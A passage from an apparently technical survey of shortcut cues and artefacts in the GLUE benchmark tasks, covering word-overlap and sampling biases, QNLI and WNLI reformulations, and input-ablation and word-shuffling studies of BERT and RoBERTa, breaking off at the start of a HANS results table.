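The first column averages roughly 40, with MNLI at about 36. The word average's overall score of 58.9 is about 19 points higher, and the gain is spread very unevenly over the tasks.

### Sentiment words in SST-2

SST-2 is supposed to test whether a system can work out the attitude of a whole sentence, including how negation and contrast affect its words. The easiest cue to use is the presence of words like "awful" or "compelling". The word-average model scores 30 points above guessing by using such cues, and BERT gains another 15 by using the rest of the sentence.

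A model that averages a sentence's words must get either "not dull but clever" or "not clever but dull" wrong, because the two have the same average. It also gets little help from the words in GLUE's own example of a negative item, "hide new secretions from the parental units", since none of them expresses praise or blame.

In *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2022) looked directly for sentiment words. After they deleted all nouns from the development sentences, RoBERTa still labelled 761 correctly. A program that looks words up in a sentiment dictionary found the right sentiment in 383 of those. When they also deleted the adjectives, RoBERTa labelled 672 correctly, and the program found the right sentiment in only 125 of those.

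Half is probably an underestimate for the first case, because the dictionary program is crude. It rates "an unclassifiably awful in - and", which is what remains of one negative review, as positive. The second case is harder to explain by a bad dictionary. RoBERTa must be getting a good deal of information from words that no one would list as sentiment words.

Critics use "awful" about films they dislike, both in SST-2 and elsewhere. The word is a surface cue, but hardly an artefact in the way that "nobody" is in MNLI, because its link with the label doesn't come from how SST-2 was built.

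### CoLA

In CoLA, a model must judge whether a sentence is grammatical. The word average scores 0.0, the same as uninformed guessing. "Ann wrote the book" and "Ann the book wrote" contain the same words, so their averages are identical. Linguists who want to illustrate a rule also tend to change as little as possible between the good sentence and the bad one.

The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because Skip-Thought, an encoder that does read words in order, also scored 0.0. Three other ready-made encoders scored between 4.5 and 7.7. The classifiers on top of these encoders may have been too weak. Recurrent networks that Wang and colleagues trained on CoLA itself scored 15.7, or 35.0 with ELMo's word representations.

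Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested this more directly in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* by shuffling the words of the development sentences, which lowered a fine-tuned RoBERTa's score from 58.8 to 1.7. The words alone are therefore almost useless here. But a model could still use cues in short sequences, by learning that certain neighbouring words never go together in good English. Averaging and shuffling both destroy such cues, so neither test shows whether a model relies on them or has a wider knowledge of grammar.

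### Shared words in MRPC and STS-B

For the tasks that compare two sentences, the obvious cue is how many words they share. MRPC is supposed to test whether a system recognises that two sentences from the news mean the same thing. To see how far overlap goes, one first has to get the floor right. About 68 per cent of the pairs in the dataset are equivalent, and 66.5 per cent of those in the test set. A system that always answers "equivalent" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.665, so its F1 is

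2 × 0.665 × 1 / (0.665 + 1) = 0.799

The word average's F1 of 81.5 is less than two points above this floor, and its accuracy of 73.4 is about seven points above the accuracy floor.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) tested overlap on its own in *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets*. They gave a classifier only 15 numbers for each pair, not the words themselves. These included the difference in length, the percentage of shared words, and how many short word sequences the sentences have in common. The classifier got 73.9 per cent right on MRPC, slightly more than the word average, and more than the 70.6 per cent they cite for a recurrent network that was given the words.

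Some of the remaining quarter of the pairs reverse the cue. Talman and colleagues give two examples. In one pair, both sentences report that a man named Arison called someone a pioneer of the world music movement with a deep love of Brazilian music. The sentences share most of their words but are labelled "not equivalent", presumably because one says "may have been" and the other adds that the person was a pioneer before the term existed. In the other pair, one sentence says the FBI has subpoenaed an internet company, and the other says the company is helping the FBI find whoever uploaded a virus. That pair is labelled "equivalent". A system that counted shared words would probably get both pairs wrong. Researchers later built a test set, PAWS, from pairs with high overlap and different meanings.

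BERT's score of 85.4 shows that it does more than count shared words, but it could be matching synonyms. Talman and colleagues deleted all nouns from sentence pairs and found that 76 per cent of the pairs RoBERTa still labelled correctly contained two words listed as paraphrases of each other in a database.

This approach works better on STS-B, which asks for a rating of similarity, because sentences about the same things usually are similar. "A plane is taking off" and "An air plane is taking off" get the top rating, which a system can work out from the words alone. The word average's ratings have a correlation of 0.612 with the human ratings. Squaring that gives the share of the variation they account for, which is 37 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for BERT and 86 per cent for people.

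One of the recurrent baselines, with both attention and ELMo, could use word order, but when the team trained it on STS-B alone, with 5,749 pairs, it scored 55.5, lower than the word average. Few STS-B pairs seem to depend on word order. The RoBERTa model that lost nearly all of its score on shuffled CoLA sentences still scored 85.2 on shuffled STS-B pairs, down from 89.9.

A single sentence from an STS-B pair is no use for predicting the pair's similarity score. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the first sentence of each pair, RoBERTa's correlation fell to 0.051. They had trained the model on whole pairs, so this test isn't a proper partial-input baseline, but a low correlation is what one would expect in a task where nobody wrote sentences to fit a label.

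### How Quora chose its question pairs

The task in QQP is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Wang and colleagues observed that the test set has a different balance of labels from the training set, so the 63 per cent of training pairs that are not duplicates is an unreliable baseline for the word average's accuracy of 79.1 per cent. We can roughly estimate the difference in balance from the published scores.

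F1 equals 2TP / (2TP + errors), where TP is the percentage of all test pairs that the system correctly labels as duplicates, and errors are 100 minus the accuracy. The strengthened BERT that led the leaderboard in May 2019 had an accuracy of 89.6 and an F1 of 72.7, so its errors were 10.4 per cent and TP works out at 13.8 per cent. The errors include the duplicates it missed, so duplicates make up between 13.8 and 24.2 per cent of the test set.

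Always answering "not duplicate" would then be right at least 76 per cent of the time. The word average is at most about three points better, and may be worse. But its F1 of 51.4 shows that it learned something, since always answering "duplicate" would get no more than 39.

Overlap also carries some information in QQP. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on overlap and length, and it got 68.2 per cent on a test set with equal numbers of duplicates and non-duplicates. They got a more surprising result without using the text at all.

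Zhang and colleagues calculated three numbers for every pair of questions in QQP: how many pairs the first question appears in, how many the second appears in, and how many other questions are paired with both. If a dataset consisted of the pairs 1–2, 1–3, 1–5, 2–3, 2–4 and 2–6, the numbers for 1–2 would be three, four and one, since only question 3 is paired with both. A classifier trained on these numbers, without any words from the questions, got 79.6 per cent right, against 82.6 for a recurrent network given the text. The third number alone gave 79.7.

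The reason seems to be how Quora built the dataset. Quora wrote that its first sample had "many more true examples of duplicate pairs than non-duplicates", so it added non-duplicates, including pairs of "related questions" on similar topics. Zhang and colleagues suspect that many of the added questions appear only a few times. Pairs of one common and one rare question then tend to be non-duplicates, while pairs of two common questions tend to be duplicates. They acknowledge that this explanation is a guess, but the pattern does appear in the counts.

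A system that sees one pair at a time can't count partners, but it could still pick up the bias indirectly if a question's wording is related to how often the question appears. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training a recurrent network on QQP and then pairing each of 517,970 training questions with itself, so that every pair was a duplicate. The network recognised only 89.5 per cent of them, and it tended to give lower scores to questions that occur once in the dataset. This would be strange if the network only compared meanings, and it suggests that the network had partly learned which questions Quora added.

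To estimate how much the bias contributes to the score, they gave each pair a weight that cancels it. If duplicates and non-duplicates are equally common overall, a pair's weight is one divided by the share of pairs with the same counts that have its label. For example, if 90 of 100 pairs with the same counts are duplicates, each duplicate gets a weight of 1/0.9 = 1.11 and each non-duplicate a weight of 1/0.1 = 10. Both labels then have a total weight of 100, and the counts no longer predict the label. The weights can be used in testing, training or both.

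| | Ordinary test | Weighted test |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest label | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| The three counts, no text | 79.6 | 54.4 |
| Network with ordinary training | 84.0 | 78.8 |
| Network with weighted training | 82.9 | 80.1 |

The network's lead over always guessing the most common label shrinks from 34 points to 27, so about a fifth of the original lead comes from how Quora sampled the pairs. I would not rely on the exact fraction.

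The weights range from 0.51 to 4,953, so a few pairs can sway the result, and the counts still predict the labels slightly after weighting. Zhang and colleagues also used a different test set from GLUE's, so the size of the effect on GLUE scores is unknown. The same three counts are useless on MRPC (66.7 per cent) and on MNLI, where they do worse than always guessing the most common label.

Weighted training also helped on other data. Among networks trained on QQP, it raised accuracy on MRPC from 51.9 per cent with ordinary training to 56.8. Both scores are below the 68 per cent or so that always answering "equivalent" would have achieved. What these networks learned about sameness from Quora's questions did not carry over to news sentences, perhaps partly because the two datasets use different standards for labelling a pair as the same.

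### QNLI and the flaw in its first release

In QNLI, a model must decide whether a sentence from Wikipedia answers a question. A sentence that answers a question usually repeats some of its words, so word overlap would be a strong cue if Wang and colleagues had not filtered the pairs. They kept pairs in which the sentence most similar to the question did not answer it, and an equal number in which the answering sentence was the most similar but another was nearly as similar.

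The filter was based on similarity between averaged word vectors, the same representation that the order-free baseline uses. That baseline still scored 72.1 on the filtered dataset, 22 points above guessing, so it must be using something other than overall similarity. It is probably using the fit between the question word and the kind of words in the sentence. "When did the third Digimon series begin?" calls for a date, and a sentence about the series' darker tone doesn't have one. A system could classify many pairs correctly this way, but it couldn't rule out a sentence that gives the date of some other event.

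BERT appears to do well on QNLI without learning much that is specific to the dataset. Nangia and Bowman fine-tuned it on 500 QNLI examples and it scored 85.7, well above the word-averaging model trained on more than 100,000. They point out that BERT's pretraining text and QNLI both draw on Wikipedia, which may explain part of this result.

Wang and colleagues wrote that systems could treat the first release of QNLI as an easier task than the one they described, and that they had released a new version to prevent this. They did not name the easier task, but the scores suggest it was ranking. In *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding*, Liu, He and colleagues (2019) described MT-DNN, a version of BERT trained further on the GLUE tasks together. For QNLI, they gathered the candidate sentences for each question and trained the model to score the right one above the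 others. On the first release's development set, BERT classified 90.5 per cent of the items correctly. When it was fine-tuned on QNLI alone but with ranking, it got 96.1 per cent.

Comparing two sentences is much easier than classifying each one separately, as a simple probability model shows. Suppose a model gives every sentence a score, and the scores of right and wrong sentences follow two bell curves of equal width, a distance d apart. A classifier puts its cut-off halfway between the curves, and its accuracy is Φ(d/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and d is measured in standard deviations. If exactly one of two sentences is known to be right, the model can pick the one with the higher score, which is correct with probability Φ(d/√2). An accuracy of 90.5 per cent implies a d of 2.62, and ranking with the same scores would then give 96.8 per cent. This is close to the 96.1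 per cent that the ranking network achieved, so the change of format could account for the entire gain without any better understanding of the sentences.

The knowledge that one of the candidates must be right comes from how the team built the dataset. Someone who wants to know whether a given sentence answers a question doesn't have it. It also made the leaderboard misleading, because systems were solving different tasks. On the second version of the dataset, MT-DNN's lead over BERT on the development set shrank from 6.9 points to 0.5 (92.9 against 92.4).

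The repair did not last. *RoBERTa* reports that by July 2019 leading systems were again comparing candidates, this time using sentences mined from the training set.

*RoBERTa* acknowledges that ranking the QNLI items "significantly simplifies the task", and reports 94.7 per cent on the development set for plain classification and 98.9 per cent on the test set for ranking. The bell-curve formula happens to convert 94.7 to 98.9, although the second figure also comes from several models combined. *FreeLB* (2019), which describes a training method built on RoBERTa, also used ranking, and grouped the items by matching their questions. The difference of about four points on QNLI moved the GLUE average by nearly half a point, at a time when the top two systems were 0.1 points apart.

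### RTE

RTE tests the same skill as MNLI, but with two labels instead of three, and its items come from a series of annual competitions. Its hypotheses contain far fewer clues to the correct label than MNLI's. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs in each dataset's hypotheses. It got 54.3 per cent right on MNLI, where chance is 33, and 47.7 per cent on RTE, where chance is 50.

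On RTE's 277 development items, 47.7 per cent is 132 correct answers, while always choosing "not entailment" gives 146. A result below chance might suggest a cue that predicts the wrong label, but guessing on so few items typically lands within about three points of 50, so this score is ordinary for a classifier that has learned nothing useful. With only 2,490 training items, the classifier could also have missed a weak cue.

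A simple comparison of the two sentences doesn't help much on RTE either. The word-average baseline scores 54.1 on the 3,000 test items, which is slightly above chance and far below its score on QNLI. High scores on RTE are therefore harder to attribute to surface cues than high scores on MNLI.

Liu and colleagues got 72.0 per cent on the development set when they fine-tuned their network on RTE alone, and 83.4 when they also trained it on the other GLUE tasks, including MNLI. RoBERTa's developers likewise started from their MNLI model. It is hard to see how shortcuts learned from MNLI, such as reading the label off the hypothesis, could add 11 points on RTE, where the hypothesis is such a weak guide to the label. Either the model transferred some real skill in comparing sentences, or both datasets contain a cue across the two sentences that the word average cannot detect.

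### WNLI and its development set

WNLI is the only task built from material that experts wrote specifically to defeat surface cues. A single word decides the answer to each of its pronoun puzzles. In an invented example, the hypothesis "Tom had been rude" follows from "Tom apologised to Ben because he had been rude" but not from "Tom scolded Ben because he had been rude".

When the first premise is in the training data and the second is in the development set, a model that repeats the label it memorised gets the second item wrong. Two of the GLUE baselines scored 9.9 per cent on the development set, or seven items out of 71. Reversing all their answers would have got 64 right, or 90 per cent. Guessing is very unlikely to produce so low a score, so the models must have learned the training hypotheses very well.

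This is a practical problem because developers use the development set to decide when to stop training and which version of a model to keep. On WNLI, a higher development score may only mean that the model has learned less. *Can You Tell Me How to Get Past Sesame Street?* (2018), which compares pretraining methods, reports that few of its models reached even the 56.3 per cent that a model would get on WNLI by always choosing the most common label. It replaces the lower scores with that figure.

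The test set contains new sentences from fiction, so memorising neither helps nor hurts there. Of the test items, 65.1 per cent are "not entailment". Liu and colleagues noted in February 2019 that no submitted system had scored higher than that. Nangia and Bowman found that this was still true in May, while their crowdworkers scored 95.9. Wang and colleagues add in the SuperGLUE paper that many teams submitted the most common label for every item. This was sensible, because OpenAI's GPT scored 53.4 on WNLI and would have gained 1.3 points on its GLUE average by answering "not entailment" throughout.

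Some papers blamed the task for these results. Nangia and Bowman blamed the models, which they thought did poorly on tasks with little training data and no simple cues. The human score supports their view, but what happened next suggests that the format was also part of the problem.

Within a few months, systems were scoring around 90 per cent. RoBERTa's developers replaced the original format with SuperGLUE's version of the data, which marks the pronoun and the phrase it might refer to. They used a standard language tool to find other noun phrases in the sentence, and trained the model to score the correct phrase above the others. This method can't use training items in which the proposed phrase is wrong, so they discarded more than half of the training data, but the model still scored 89.0 on the test set.

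As in QNLI, the model compares candidates instead of judging a single pair. But ranking alone can't explain the rise to 89 from a score no better than always guessing the most common label, because comparing a model's scores doesn't help if they carry no information. It seems more likely that the encoders already had some of the knowledge needed, and that 635 training pairs in the original format were too few to bring it out.

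The change had a large effect on the leaderboard. XLNet, for example, scored 88.4 overall, above the human average of 87.1, but this included 90.4 on WNLI. With the usual 65.1 on that task, it would have averaged 85.6, below the human average. Many researchers have since dropped the task. *Efficient Distributed Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2025) describes leaving WNLI out of GLUE results as standard because of its adversarial development set, so recent GLUE averages often cover only eight tasks.

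## What survives when words are removed or shuffled

Input ablation does not require a guess about the cue, unlike the searches described so far, which each began with a candidate such as a negation word or the number of shared words. Researchers take a model that does well on a task, delete or shuffle words in the items, and measure how much of the score remains. If the model still gives the right answers when the text no longer makes sense, its score on the original text is weaker evidence that it understood that text, though how much weaker depends on why the answers are still right.

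### Removing one kind of word

Talman and colleagues applied this method to the smaller version of RoBERTa on every GLUE task except WNLI. They used a program to tag each word with its word class, then deleted all the words of one class (nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs, pronouns, determiners, conjunctions or numerals) from the training data, the test items or both. With eight tasks, eight word classes and three choices of where to delete, they had 192 set-ups. They tested on the development sets because GLUE does not publish its test labels.

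Deleting the nouns often leaves a reader with very little information. Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) had already tried the method on inference data in *NLI Data Sanity Check*, which prints some of the MNLI pairs that BERT still labelled correctly without their nouns. One has the premise "To be sure, not all are." and the hypothesis "Every single is a." A reader could probably work out its label, contradiction, from "not all" and "every single". Another pair is "In the other, the beat the." and "The are a better." Its label is neutral, and it is hard to see how a reader could infer that from the remaining words.

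In the 2022 study, removing the nouns from the test items cost RoBERTa 15 points on MNLI and 16 on RTE. These losses look alike but aren't. Guessing gets 33 per cent on MNLI, so RoBERTa kept most of its lead over guessing. On RTE guessing gets 50, and the lead almost disappeared. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, who repeated the experiments with large language models in 2026, allow for this by calculating what share of its above-chance score a system keeps. This is its retention, R:

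R = 100 × (ablated score − chance) / (clean score − chance)

For the two inference tasks this gives

MNLI: 100 × (72.85 − 33.33) / (87.89 − 33.33) = 72

RTE: 100 × (53.79 − 50) / (70.04 − 50) = 19

The table shows the formula's result for each of the eight tasks. RoBERTa had learned each task from intact training data, and only the test items had words removed.

| Task | Chance | Intact | Without nouns | R | Without verbs | R |
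|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50 | 94.61 | 87.27 | 84 | 89.33 | 88 |
| MRPC | 50 | 88.73 | 82.35 | 84 | 85.54 | 92 |
| MNLI | 33.33 | 87.89 | 72.85 | 72 | 77.61 | 81 |
| STS-B | 0 | 90.08 | 56.12 | 62 | 85.54 | 95 |
| QQP | 50 | 91.32 | 72.57 | 55 | 86.01 | 87 |
| QNLI | 50 | 92.64 | 71.02 | 49 | 87.41 | 88 |
| CoLA | 0 | 64.05 | 17.75 | 28 | 4.30 | 7 |
| RTE | 50 | 70.04 | 53.79 | 19 | 65.70 | 78 |

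The figures depend on what counts as chance. On MRPC, picking one of the two labels at random scores 50 per cent, but always answering "equivalent" scores about 68. When nouns are removed, RoBERTa keeps 84 per cent of its above-chance MRPC score if chance is 50, but 69 per cent if chance is 68, which is less than it keeps on MNLI. The share kept on QQP falls from 55 to 34 per cent if chance is set at 63, the percentage of pairs that are not duplicates. On RTE it falls from 19 to 6 per cent, because RoBERTa's 149 correct answers out of 277 are only three more than always choosing the more common label would give. The higher baseline seems fairer, since a system can reach it without reading anything. But it isn't a true zero either, because a model may choose the rarer label too often when words are missing and score below it.

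Low retention also needs careful interpretation, because removing or shuffling words can make the original label wrong. A sentence that has lost its verb is usually ungrammatical, but a model that calls it unacceptable is marked wrong if the original CoLA sentence was labelled acceptable. Similarly, "not entailment" is a sensible answer to an RTE pair that no longer means anything, even if the original label was "entailment".

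When Talman and colleagues deleted the nouns from MNLI's training data but left the test items intact, RoBERTa scored 85.64, just 2.24 points below normal. The same model's score fell to 77.46 when the nouns were deleted from the test items too, so it was still using nouns when they were available. It had seen none in fine-tuning, so it presumably relied on what it had learned about them in pretraining.

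Deleting the nouns from both training and test items better measures how much information the remaining words carry, because the model can adapt to the damaged text. This raised the score without nouns from 71.02 to 82.02 on QNLI and from 72.57 to 84.17 on QQP. At least half of the original loss on these tasks therefore came from the strangeness of the text, not from missing information.

After being fine-tuned on RTE examples with the nouns removed, RoBERTa scored 47.29% on both intact and noun-less items. That is 131 out of 277, exactly the number of items with the less common label, so the model had probably learned to give the same answer to everything. The score reflects the effect of fine-tuning on only 2,490 damaged examples more than the importance of nouns.

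### Shuffling the words

Shuffling changes the order of the words but keeps all of them. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and a related encoder, ALBERT, on seven GLUE tasks. For the six tasks with two labels, they kept only items that a model had answered correctly, with equal numbers of each label, so every model started at 100 per cent accuracy and chance was 50 per cent. They then shuffled the words in one sentence of each item and left any other sentence intact. In separate tests, they shuffled chunks of three words or swapped two nouns. The table gives average accuracy over the three models.

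| Task | Words shuffled | Three-word chunks shuffled | Two nouns swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 50.7 | 56.4 | 71.8 |
| RTE | 75.7 | 85.2 | 85.9 |
| QQP | 83.2 | 89.0 | 86.9 |
| MRPC | 83.9 | 89.4 | 96.5 |
| SST-2 | 84.0 | 90.6 | 97.8 |
| QNLI | 89.4 | 95.3 | 94.3 |

Retention under full shuffling is 1 per cent for CoLA, 51 per cent for RTE and 79 per cent for QNLI. On STS-B, the correlation with human ratings fell only from 89.67 to 87.80.

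The noun swaps are in some ways more revealing, because they leave the grammar intact. One QNLI question is how long Phillips managed the Apollo missions. When the swap changed this to how long Apollo managed the Phillips missions, RoBERTa still assigned 99 per cent confidence to the same sentence answering it. On SST-2, by contrast, a high score after a swap is not a fault, because swapping two nouns in a film review seldom changes whether the review is positive or negative.

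Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, measured how often RoBERTa gave the same answer before and after such changes, whether or not it was right. When they sorted the words of MNLI hypotheses alphabetically, 79 per cent of the answers stayed the same, and the model's average confidence was about 95 per cent. One hypothesis became "back certain distinctions imperative in is looking making on past the", and RoBERTa still answered "entailment". A model they fine-tuned only on shuffled MNLI pairs reached at least 97 per cent of the usual accuracy on intact ones.

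Both studies left one sentence of each MNLI, RTE or QNLI pair unchanged. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) shuffled both sentences. They made 100 versions of each MNLI pair, with every word moved from its original place, and tested the larger version of RoBERTa on them. The model labelled at least one version correctly for 98.7 per cent of the pairs, compared with an accuracy of 90.6 per cent on the unshuffled pairs. But a program that picked one of the three labels at random would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 tries, so the 98.7 per cent figure means very little.

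When RoBERTa had labelled an intact sentence pair correctly, it also labelled 70.7 per cent of the shuffled versions correctly. When it had got the intact pair wrong, it labelled 38.3 per cent of the shuffled versions correctly. Together these figures imply an accuracy of about 67 per cent on shuffled pairs and a retention of about 60 per cent. InferSent, an older recurrent network with an accuracy of only 65.8 per cent on intact pairs, was right on 84.2 per cent of the shuffled versions of pairs it had labelled correctly. The stronger model therefore depended more on word order, which suggests that its higher score did not come only from matching words better.

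### Pretraining on shuffled text

All of these encoders were pretrained on billions of words in normal order before fine-tuning. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) instead pretrained RoBERTa from scratch on books and Wikipedia with the words shuffled within every sentence. They then fine-tuned it on GLUE and PAWS in normal order. PAWS consists of sentence pairs that share most of their words but only sometimes mean the same thing. For comparison, they also fine-tuned a RoBERTa with random starting values and no pretraining.

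| Task | Normal pretraining | Shuffled pretraining | No pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 92.5 | 89.1 | 62.2 |
| RTE | 73.6 | 68.5 | 53.0 |
| SST-2 | 93.8 | 90.4 | 82.0 |
| MRPC | 89.1 | 86.1 | 70.3 |
| MNLI, matched | 86.1 | 82.6 | 65.7 |
| PAWS | 94.5 | 89.7 | 56.6 |

Pretraining on shuffled text lowered scores by an average of 3.3 points on the tasks scored by accuracy. A model without pretraining is a better baseline than guessing, because the question is how much of the benefit of pretraining depends on word order. On MNLI, normal pretraining added 20.4 points to that baseline and shuffled pretraining added 16.9, or 83 per cent as much. Sinha and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps largely because it teaches a model which words occur together.

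The finished models may still have used word order, since fine-tuning could have taught it to them. To check, Sinha and colleagues also shuffled the fine-tuning data and tested the models on normal sentences. Accuracy hardly fell on QQP and QNLI but fell noticeably on the other tasks, most of all on CoLA, RTE and PAWS. The sentence pairs in PAWS differ more in word order than in vocabulary, yet a model pretrained on scrambled sentences reached 89.7 on it after fine-tuning on normal ones.

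*Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues, 2022) argued in reply that the shuffling had not removed all trace of order. Encoders split long words into pieces, and Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before the split, so the pieces of each word stayed together in the right order. In short sentences, shuffling also leaves some neighbouring words side by side by accident. Ravishankar and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's vectors which of two words came first in a normal sentence. With 10,000 examples, it was right 71.8 per cent of the time for the model trained on shuffled text and 80.4 per cent for the one trained on normal text. It did no better than chance for a model that had no information about word positions.

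The shuffled model lost only 1.75 points on average on two SuperGLUE tasks, but 8.1 on a group of more context-sensitive tasks. On WinoGrande, a large set of pronoun puzzles whose designers had filtered out easy cues, accuracy fell from 62.9 to 55.7 per cent. Guessing gets 50, so the shuffled model kept 44 per cent of the original margin above chance. The small losses on GLUE therefore seem to be partly due to the GLUE tasks themselves.

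### Why a damaged item can still get the right answer

One explanation for high retention is that a cue to the label remains in the text. If so, the score should depend more on which words are removed than on how much meaning is lost. Results from Talman and colleagues (2021) fit this fairly well. BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell from 83.7 to 69.8 when nouns were removed, and to 52.9 when only nouns and verbs were kept, although most readers would find the nouns and verbs more informative than the text without nouns. Removing adverbs lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, even though MNLI's development items contain more than four times as many nouns as adverbs. Per word removed, the drop was nearly four times as large for adverbs as for nouns.

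Removing adverbs also removes "not", which would hurt both a model that used it as a cue for contradiction and one that understood every word, since "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence. The contrast between MNLI and RTE is better evidence. Both test inference, but without nouns RoBERTa kept 72 per cent of its score on MNLI, where the hypotheses are full of cues, and 19 per cent on RTE, where they are not. The result was similar on the first part of Adversarial NLI, whose writers tried to fool a model. There, a larger RoBERTa fell from 73.8 to 43.7 without nouns, a retention of 26 per cent. However, the premises are much longer, so each item loses about 28 nouns, compared with about eight in MNLI.

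For QNLI, Pham and colleagues looked for the cue inside RoBERTa. The model has 144 attention heads, which are components that link words to one another, and they found 15 that linked similar words in the question and the sentence. Switching these off reduced accuracy from 100 to 75.5 per cent on items that the model had answered correctly, while switching off 15 randomly chosen heads reduced it only to 97.0 per cent. The model depends on matching words, but it is less clear that this is a shortcut, since a person looking for the answer to a question also starts by finding the sentence that mentions the same things.

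Another plausible explanation is that the model fills in the missing words, which encoders learn to do in pretraining. Talman and colleagues tested this on MRPC by replacing the first noun of each sentence with a blank and having RoBERTa predict the word. It was right 34.1 per cent of the time when the rest of the sentence was intact, but only 14.7 per cent when the other nouns were missing too. For verbs, the figures were 66.4 and 31.1 per cent. Talman and colleagues think this could partly explain the high MRPC scores.

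Filling in the missing nouns is unlikely to explain much of the scores on items without nouns. In this check, the model was shown where each noun was missing and still got six out of seven wrong. The ablated items have no blanks, so filling in their nouns should be harder. The check does not count near misses such as "firm" for "company", which might help with a paraphrase. But if filling in nouns were the main reason for the scores, we would expect it to help on RTE too, since RTE also draws on news, and the RTE score without nouns was close to chance.

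High retention can also mean that the task rarely depends on what the researchers removed, in which case people should do well on the damaged items too. This is plausible for SST-2. With its nouns removed, one review reads "it proves quite compelling as an intense, brooding", which most readers would still recognise as praise. Pham and colleagues estimate that a single influential word is enough to label at least 60 per cent of SST-2's development sentences. If the task rarely depends on the missing words, a retention of 84 per cent shows that it is easy and doesn't count against the model.

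Testing human readers is the best way to distinguish this explanation from a hidden cue, but neither study by Talman and colleagues reports how well people label the items without nouns. Gupta and colleagues did test people on their own damaged items, and the scores were close to chance. Crowdworkers gave the original label to 35 per cent of 450 damaged MNLI items, compared with 77 per cent of intact ones. On SST-2, the figures were 49 and 83 per cent.

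The crowdworkers' 35 per cent score covers more than shuffled text, though, so the comparison is less fair to them than it looks. Only some of the 450 items were reordered versions of the original. In others, a program had replaced half of the words with random ones, or replaced the hypothesis with a sorted copy of the premise, which removed the information needed to work out the original label.

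Sinha and colleagues gave 200 shuffled MNLI pairs to two experts on inference, who labelled 58 and 38 per cent of them correctly. RoBERTa had got all 200 right, but the pairs were chosen for that reason. A fairer comparison uses the 100 pairs that RoBERTa had also labelled correctly in normal order. The experts scored 65 and 41 per cent on these, while RoBERTa is right on about 71 per cent of shuffled versions of such pairs in general. One expert was not far behind the model, so a patient reader can use some of the information that survives shuffling, but the experts' scores differ too much to estimate how much.

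Gupta and colleagues argue that a reliable model should be unsure about meaningless text and label it at random. This is reasonable, but a model that cannot reject an item has to choose some label, and the remaining words are often a fair basis for a guess. Models can also learn to treat scrambled text differently with little loss of accuracy on normal text. When Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa to be as uncertain as possible about shuffled pairs, the share of MNLI pairs with at least one correctly labelled shuffle fell from 98.4 to 32.8 per cent, while accuracy on unshuffled pairs went from 90.5 to 90.8 per cent.

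Pham and colleagues got a similar result by first training RoBERTa to recognise sentences in which two words had been swapped. After fine-tuning on RTE, its accuracy on shuffled items was 64.0 per cent, compared with 80.8 without the extra training, while its ordinary score rose slightly, from 72.2 to 73.2. Two models can therefore have nearly the same GLUE score and differ widely in how they handle word order. The result doesn't prove that the extra training improved the model's understanding of normal sentences, because a model that can detect scrambling may still label them from a few words.

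## Test sets on which a shortcut gives the wrong answer

Researchers build a challenge set from grammatical sentences with clear labels, chosen so that a particular shortcut gives the wrong label. A model that uses the shortcut will make predictable mistakes on items that people can solve. Shuffled and incomplete sentences, by contrast, often have no right answer, so a model's score on them is hard to interpret.

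*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a challenge set for models trained on MNLI. It targets three rules that each predict entailment from some form of overlap between the two sentences.

| Rule | Predict entailment if the hypothesis is | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Made up of words from the premise | "The lawyer was advised by the actor." / "The actor advised the lawyer." | "The doctor was paid by the actor." / "The doctor paid the actor." |
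| Subsequence | An unbroken run of words from the premise | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer." / "Tourists helped the lawyer." | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." |
| Constituent | A complete grammatical unit of the premise | "Before the actor slept, the senator ran." / "The actor slept." | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." |

A program generated 30,000 items, 1,000 from each of 30 templates. For each rule, five templates produce items on which the rule gives the right answer, and five produce items on which it gives the wrong answer. Every constituent is also a subsequence, and every subsequence has complete lexical overlap, so McCoy and colleagues made sure that the items for one rule did not also fall under a narrower one.

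McCoy and colleagues also controlled for two explanations of a model's answers. A model could reject "The book read the student" as absurd without comparing it with the premise, so they chose nouns and verbs that make plausible sentences in either order. To see that "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", a reader has to know that a clause can follow "believed", so they used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI's training data in each construction that the items require.

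Learning these rules helps a model on MNLI, because they usually give the right answer in its training data. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training items that support the lexical overlap rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right in 89 per cent of the cases where it applies. The counts are 1,274 against 72 for the subsequence rule and 1,004 against 58 for the constituent rule. In 133 of the 261 exceptions to the lexical overlap rule, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle these by learning a second rule about negation and keeping the first, so the exceptions are weaker evidence against the overlap rule than their number suggests.

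### How four models did on HANS

These counts show that MNLI contains an artefact. McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI and tested them on HANS to find out whether they had learned the corresponding shortcuts. The models were DA, which compares the words of the two sentences but ignores their order; ESIM, a recurrent network; SPINN, which combines words according to a grammatical analysis of the sentence; and the smaller version of BERT. HANS has only two labels, so neutral and contradiction both count as "not entailment". The table gives percentage accuracy on lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent items, in that order.

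| Model | MNLI | HANS, rule right | HANS, rule wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
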